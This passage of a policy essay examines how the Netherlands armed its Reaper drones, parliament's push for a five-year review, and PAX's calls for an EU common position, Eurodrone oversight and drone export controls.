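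Van der Maat also argued that the Reaper always meets the Dutch requirement of meaningful human control, under which people must keep real control over any use of a weapon, because its crew steers it continuously and decides on every shot. The AIV had classed the armed Reaper as a partly autonomous weapon, so Hammelburg kept returning to the subject. The government's argument on this point was strong. Even Van Apeldoorn, who opposed arming the drones, told the senate that armed drones are not autonomous weapons, because a pilot flies them from a distance.

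But Zwijnenburg had asked where and under what law the Netherlands would kill, and human control does not answer that. An intelligence service can still give the wrong name to a crew in full control of its aircraft.

Ollongren came closer to answering his question in a letter of 22 June 2023, which Hammelburg had requested. She wrote that the same legal framework applies to every use of weapons, including by the Reaper. Each operation needs a basis in international law. Humanitarian law and human rights law both apply in an armed conflict, and only human rights law applies outside one.

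The forces then turn this framework into instructions for each operation. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence, the rules of engagement specify when soldiers may use force, and the targeting directive specifies what they may use it against. Ollongren also confirmed that when the government deployed a weapon such as the Reaper, article 100 letters would set out the legal framework and the possible risk of civilian casualties.

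Ollongren's statement on force outside armed conflict was valuable because she made no exception for killing from the air abroad, where lawyers dispute how far human rights law applies. If the government keeps to what she wrote, a Dutch crew may not kill a suspect in a peaceful country merely because he belongs to a hostile group.

But she did not explain how the government decides whether an armed conflict exists, or whether it thinks a conflict with an armed group extends to the group's members in other countries. A future cabinet could therefore apply the looser rules to a distant suspect without contradicting her letter. She also did not rule out using armed Reapers outside armed conflict, where Zwijnenburg had asked for limits.

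It is reasonable to leave some of these details to each operation, because conflicts differ, a general rule written years in advance may not fit any of them, and an enemy can read whatever the government publishes. These concerns justify secrecy about particular targets and tactics, but they are a poor reason for silence about how the government tells war from peace, since that view should not change with each mission.

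### How the House won a review

The defence committee discussed the A-letter and the legal letter on 28 June 2023, along with fourteen other letters on subjects including submarines, helicopters and radios. Four members attended, including the chair. Stoffer of the SGP worked out that he had less than nineteen seconds for each item.

Hammelburg asked for a yearly report on how the forces used the armed Reapers, with a comparison to the F-35. He feared that a drone would be easier to use than a jet. Van der Maat refused. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), he said that an article 100 letter always comes before any use of weapons and that the ministry does not report on weapon use afterwards, including for the F-35. It does, however, report each use to the public prosecution service and the military police.

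That is a real check, but prosecutors look for crimes. A series of lawful strikes could kill more civilians than expected, or show that the government was using force more often than before, without giving prosecutors a crime to pursue.

In a motion on 6 July, Hammelburg and Krul asked the cabinet to evaluate the use of the armed Reapers after five years and inform the House (*Motie van de leden Hammelburg en Krul*, 2023). Hammelburg said he wanted certainty that armed drones would not cause more casualties than other weapons used from the air. Van der Maat replied that the ministry did not normally review a new capability separately, but he left the decision to the House (Tweede Kamer, *Materieel*).

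The motion passed that evening. Seventeen parties and independent members voted for it, from the Socialists and GroenLinks to the CDA and SGP, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Materieel*. They included parties that had disagreed about arming the Reaper a year earlier but now agreed to check the results. The VVD, PVV and Forum voor Democratie voted against.

Hammelburg and Krul did not specify when the five years begin, so the review could fall in 2028, counting from the vote, or in 2031, counting from the first flight with practice munitions. They also left out the comparison with the F-35. Without it, a review could list every Reaper strike and still not show whether the drone had made the use of force more likely, the worry Hammelburg shared with Zwijnenburg.

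### PAX's conditions and the outcome

The House did not gain the right of consent that PAX had asked for, though it supported arming the drones in a motion, debated the A-letter and kept its power over the budget. Boswijk of the CDA said in the April 2022 debate that the decision to arm was up to the forces and that the House was only showing it had no objections. A formal vote would probably also have approved arming, since the parties behind Valstar's motion had a majority even without D66, but it would have given members a chance to attach conditions before agreeing.

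The government partly met Zwijnenburg's request for a legal framework. Ollongren's letter named the applicable law three years before a Dutch Reaper flew with munitions, so the legal explanation came first, as he had asked. But the letter didn't explain how the government would apply that law in the disputed cases.

The government left the verification of targets to each mission. It did not adopt PAX's proposed ban on strikes based on intercepted signals alone, or its demand that someone verify the target on the ground. A mission's targeting directive could include both, but the government has not promised parliament that it will. The ministry's reasons for arming the drones make this omission more serious. One reason is that the Netherlands may have no other weapons in the area, but then it is also less likely to have someone nearby who can confirm who is in a house. Another is that a crew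 may have to fire before a target disappears, which leaves less time to confirm this.

The government partly met PAX's request for a defined role. Van der Maat named two tasks, striking targets that may soon disappear and protecting troops, but PAX had asked for more than a list of tasks. It did not want the forces to use the drone as a standalone weapon, and an aircraft that finds and attacks a target without help from other units could be used that way. Ollongren wrote that the choice of weapon for an operation would depend on operational considerations.

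PAX's call for evaluation was partly met. The House secured one review after five years. PAX had also wanted to know how the forces would evaluate individual strikes during and after an operation. Van der Maat said the ministry was taking steps to be more open about its use of weapons, but he did not promise a public report on each strike. Given what happened at Hawija, this is the weakest part of the government's answer.

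### The Reapers in 2026

A Dutch Reaper first flew with practice munitions on 20 August 2026. Van der Maat had expected the first operational capability by the end of September 2025, so the forces were still testing almost eleven months later. Neither Zwijnenburg nor PAX appears to have commented publicly on the flight.

In June the Netherlands assigned Reaper drones to NATO, and it has extended their mission in Romania until the end of 2027. The mission will still be running while the forces bring the weapons into service.

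These deployments expose a weakness in the 2023 assurances. Ollongren and Van der Maat both relied on article 100 letters to inform parliament, but the constitution does not require such a letter when Dutch forces defend an ally. If a Reaper fired on an attacker over NATO territory, the law of war would clearly apply and few of Zwijnenburg's objections would arise. But parliament's only assurance of a letter beforehand would be Van der Maat's statement in a committee meeting that one always comes first.

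## What does he ask of the European Union and its joint drone projects?

Zwijnenburg wants the European Union to state when and under what law its members may kill with drones, before more members have armed drones. He asked the same of the Dutch government. He argued for an EU position under his own name in an August 2017 article. PAX made more detailed demands in 2019, in a study by his colleague Foeke Postma and an accompanying statement.

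### The article of 2017

In June 2017 the European Commission announced a European Defence Fund to help member states develop and buy military equipment together, including drones and the satellite links they need. Two months later, in *Why the EU should uphold human rights in its defence policy*, Zwijnenburg (2017) objected that funding was growing without a policy to go with it. The member states and the EU institutions had no clear rules on lethal force outside the battlefield, and they had not explained the legal basis for drone strikes or the chain of command behind them.

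The chain of command is harder to settle for a group of countries than for one. One country's drone might find a man, a second country's intelligence service might identify him, and a third country's aircraft might kill him. Unless the three have agreed beforehand who decides, each can tell its own parliament that another country made the decision.

Zwijnenburg argued that drones make force easier to use, and he thought populist governments in particular would find them far too easy an answer to terrorism.

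By his account, Britain was then the only member state that had killed with drones. One British strike shows why he asked about the legal basis. In August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed two British nationals, Reyaad Khan and Ruhul Amin, in Syria, before parliament had approved air strikes there. Dorsey and Amaral (2021) add in *Military drones in Europe*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, that the British justification moved towards the broad American reading of when a threat is "imminent".

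Zwijnenburg expected other member states to follow Britain. By late 2019, France and Italy had decided to arm their drones, according to Postma's *Military Drones and the EU* (2019). In early 2021, Dorsey and Amaral counted only four European countries with confirmed armed drones: Britain, France, Serbia and Ukraine. France was the only EU member among them, since Britain had left. The Dutch decision to arm drones came a year later. Armed drones did spread through the EU as he expected, but more slowly than the urgency of his article suggested.

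His evidence of harm came almost entirely from American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. That fits his argument, since he wanted rules in place before Europeans carried out similar strikes. But it made his request easy to put off, because no government had to answer for a strike by a drone that the EU had paid for.

### Why the 2014 resolution bound no government

The article relies on a resolution the European Parliament adopted in February 2014. Members expressed "grave concern" about the use of armed drones outside the international legal framework. They wanted the EU to promote openness and accountability, allow courts to review drone strikes, and make sure victims of unlawful strikes could obtain a remedy. They also urged the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to adopt an EU common position on armed drones.

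A common position is a Council decision, normally unanimous, that requires member states to bring their national policies into line with a shared one. Parliament can question the Council on foreign and defence policy and make recommendations, but it cannot legislate in this area. Its resolution was therefore a request, which the Council could leave unanswered without breaking any rule.

Parliament also commissioned a draft of the common position it wanted. Jessica Dorsey, who co-wrote the Chatham House paper, wrote the draft, which appeared in 2017. That August, Zwijnenburg reported that neither the resolution nor the draft had led to any change of policy or even an attempt at one.

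### How EU money reached drones

Postma's November 2019 study is PAX's fullest account of the subject. Postma thanks Zwijnenburg and seven others for their help, so the study is evidence of what PAX thought and only indirectly of what Zwijnenburg did.

The EU first funded drones in 1998, through an officially civilian research programme. The programme supported thirteen projects, none of which could be explicitly about defence, but some developed technology with military uses, including for the large high-altitude drones that armed forces typically use to gather intelligence. The EU first spent its budget on openly military research in 2016. Postma argues that the civilian label kept members of the European Parliament from debating what the aircraft were for.

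He also thinks the arms industry had too much influence behind closed doors. His clearest early example is an advisory group on aerospace, which brought together heads of defence companies, European commissioners and members of the European Parliament. In 2002 the group recommended that Europe build its own unmanned aircraft for surveillance and "force projection". Member states then set up nineteen working groups on military shortages, two of them on drones.

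The example shows that companies helped write advice from which they stood to profit, but not that they created the demand. France and Britain had already named drones in 2001 as one of three shortages they wanted to address, partly because of the attacks of 11 September.

The European Defence Fund made the support open. The Commission publishes calls for proposals, and groups of companies and research institutes from several countries compete for the grants. In 2024 the Fund set aside more than 200 million euros for drones of various sizes, according to Clapp's 2025 briefing for the European Parliament's research service, *Military drone systems in the EU and global context*. But Postma found that Parliament had less leverage and less power of scrutiny under the new Fund than before.

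When PAX presented the study in Brussels, it made four requests, listed in PAX's *EU, discuss the issues of using armed drones*:

- The EU should be more open about the defence industry's influence on which weapons it develops, and make room for civil society groups to discuss the consequences.
- The Council should adopt a common position on the use of armed drones that safeguards international law.
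- The Council should commit to strong export controls, so that armed drones do not reach countries that may use them unlawfully.
- The European Parliament and national parliaments should work together to oversee governments and EU institutions.

The last request is the most practical, because neither the European Parliament nor a national parliament can oversee armed drones alone. The European Parliament helps decide the EU budget but has no say over strikes. A national parliament can bring down a government that orders a strike, but it sees only its own country's part in a joint project.

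The EU budget also gives Parliament little leverage. The 2027 budget contains 3.1 billion euros for security and defence out of 199.7 billion, the smallest of its seven headings, according to Fox and Lion's *EU agrees 2027 budget with €3.1 billion for defence* (2026). Parliament could try to attach conditions to a drone grant, such as requiring the buyers to first publish their rules on the drone's use. But the governments might then pay for the drone themselves, and they already pay most of the cost of the largest European project.

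### Eurodrone

That project is Eurodrone, a MALE drone meant to end European air forces' dependence on American and Israeli aircraft. Germany leads it, with France, Italy and Spain as partners. Airbus represents Germany and Spain, Dassault Aviation France, and Leonardo Italy. Studies began in 2015, and the four governments officially launched the programme in February 2022. Jennings (2026) reports in *Dassault questions continued relevance of Eurodrone* that they planned twenty systems of three aircraft each: seven for Germany, five for Italy, and four each for France and Spain. The EU contributed 107 million euros in 2021, and the Commission set aside another 100 million in its 2024 call for a fully European MALE drone.

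Descriptions of the Eurodrone's purpose differ. Clapp lists surveillance, reconnaissance and finding targets, which are tasks for an unarmed aircraft. Militarnyi's *France Negotiating Withdrawal from Eurodrone Program* calls it a reconnaissance and strike drone, though this Ukrainian news site is a weak source on the point. PAX complained in 2019 that the EU was presenting the development of "an armed drone" as a financial matter, and it probably meant the Eurodrone. Calling it a reconnaissance drone is little guarantee that it will stay unarmed. The Dutch Reaper was described that way too, and each country that buys the Eurodrone can decide later whether to arm it.

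Zwijnenburg's 2017 article discussed the Defence Fund and unmanned systems in general and did not name Eurodrone. The criticism of how the EU developed its armed drone comes from PAX and Postma. Neither Zwijnenburg nor PAX appears to have commented on Eurodrone's troubles in 2026.

Those troubles mostly concern France. In February, Security.Table's *Euro drone* (2026) reported that France was considering leaving. On 8 April, the French National Assembly published an update to the country's military spending plan that no longer included the Eurodrones. In June, Airbus denied that this amounted to a withdrawal. "We had four nations at the beginning, and we have four nations now," the company's head of air power said in *ILA 2026* (Jennings, 2026).

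The update became law on 16 August. The Assemblée nationale et Sénat's *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) cuts one Eurodrone system from the planned fleet by 2030 and six by 2035. France was due to receive only four systems under the joint plan, so the two documents may count differently, but the tables for both years list no Eurodrones. French lawmakers said they made the cuts because the aircraft was less suited to high-intensity war and cheaper French drones were becoming available.

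The Greek journalist Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) reports in *Eurodrone* that the German parliament's budget committee has added 291.3 million euros for Eurodrone in 2027 and 507.6 million in commitments for later years. The official reasons are design improvements and a new division of the costs, and he thinks the new division probably follows from the French decision. The extra 798.9 million euros is nearly four times what the EU has put in or set aside.

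France has dropped its purchases, but it does not seem to have formally announced that it is leaving the programme. Germany, Italy and Spain are continuing. The Eurodrone has passed its critical design review, the last major check before the companies build prototypes, according to The Defense Post's *Eurodrone Passes Critical Design Review, Moves Toward Prototype Phase*. In 2025 the first flight was due in January 2027, but it has reportedly slipped to 2029.

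Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, raised an objection that bears directly on what PAX fears. He told the French Senate on 1 July that a Eurodrone would have some use over the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, but would be "a fairly easy target" wherever the enemy could threaten it from the ground. Trappier is not neutral, since Dassault was seeking compensation from Airbus over the project, as OnAlert's *Eurodrone* (2026) reported, and he accused Airbus of trying to push his company out, according to Singsit's *Dassault Aviation confirms dispute with Airbus over Eurodrone project* (2026). But large, slow drones are vulnerable to air defences. If their missiles are useful mainly where the enemy has few such defences, governments will be tempted to use them chiefly against armed groups in weak states, the strikes whose legal basis is most disputed.

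France's withdrawal from the purchase does not remove the problem either. France still wants MALE drones, but cheaper ones of its own. If it arms them, other Europeans will have even fewer chances to ask about the rules.

### The Dutch share in European co-operation

The Tweede Kamer voted in 2015 against joining the European project, and the Netherlands stayed out of it. The Dutch instead co-operate with other Europeans on the Reaper. They belong to a users' group with France, Italy and Spain, and developed the weapons software with them.

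Such sharing is sensible for small fleets of the same aircraft, but governments find it much easier to share software than to agree on rules. Four air forces can prepare the same aircraft to drop the same bomb while their governments disagree about whether a suspect in a third country is a fighter or a civilian. The arrangement does not oblige the Dutch to take part in a partner's strike. But partners who fly the same drone can easily exchange images, crews and experience, and Zwijnenburg had been asking since the dispute about Somalia what happens to Dutch information once an ally has it.

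### Selling drones to others

In 2014, PAX asked the Dutch government to review export controls and published a report on the spread of military drones. It was concerned that a European seller can lose control over who is killed with a drone after selling it.

A 2008 EU common position on arms exports already requires governments to assess each licence against shared criteria, including the buyer's respect for human rights and humanitarian law. Each government still makes its own decision, so one may approve a sale that another would refuse. In October 2016 the United States issued a joint declaration on the export and later use of armed drones, which more than forty governments supported. They affirmed that international law applies to these weapons and that exporters should consider the buyer's record. The declaration adds little to what careful exporters already do, and it does not stop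 careless ones because it is political and has no means of enforcement.

The question arises with Eurodrone, which has India and Japan as official observers (Jennings 2026, *Airbus remains ‘positive' on Eurodrone, despite likely French exit*). Observers may not buy the drone, but the partners have an interest in finding buyers, especially since France cancelled its share. The partners would find it easier to agree on the conditions of sale before a customer is waiting.

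### Does Europe need a common position?

Governments have reasonable grounds to resist a common EU text. Defence is a national power under the EU treaties, and soldiers who carry out a strike answer to a national government. All 27 countries, some neutral and some with long experience of fighting abroad, would have to agree on the text, so it could easily be vague enough for the least careful government to sign without changing anything. It might even do harm if that government then cited it as European approval. International law also already binds every member state, as the Dutch government has argued about its own Reapers.

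The first argument is weaker than it looks, because governments also control their own arms exports and still adopted a common position on them. The argument from existing law leaves out the dispute over how far a war extends and when a threat is imminent. A useful common position would settle both questions and specify what a member state must check before it passes intelligence to a country that takes a different view. Unanimity would also be hardest to reach on these points.

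Dorsey and Amaral therefore made the more modest proposal that the EU lead the writing of guidance on good practice, with Britain taking part. They acknowledged that a binding text would be stronger in law, but feared that negotiations would stall. Guidance would not stop a government determined to keep its strikes secret, but it would give members of parliament a standard to hold that government to, and they need one. The British defence ministry reported that its air strikes between 2014 and 2019 had killed or injured 4,315 Islamic State fighters and killed one civilian, figures that few outside the ministry believed.

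Chatham House has no part in PAX's campaign, but its paper is not wholly independent support for it. The Open Society Foundations funded both the project and Postma's study. Dorsey, who had drafted the common position for the European Parliament, later argued against armed drones alongside Zwijnenburg in the Dutch press. The paper's concession that a binding text might be out of reach carries more weight because it comes from someone who wanted one.

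Clapp reports that the European Parliament still wants openness, firm export controls and human control over every decision to kill. But it now also supports joint purchases of drones and wants to involve Ukrainian manufacturers. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has led European politicians to associate drones less with Reapers over Yemen than with cheap aircraft holding back an invading army. That makes it harder to interest them in rules for targeted killing, though the legal questions are the same as in 2014.

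The Council does not appear to have adopted a common position on armed drones by December 2026. In 2025, Clapp described the rules as fragmented because detailed EU law governs civilian drones, while military drones fall under international law, which each government interprets for itself.
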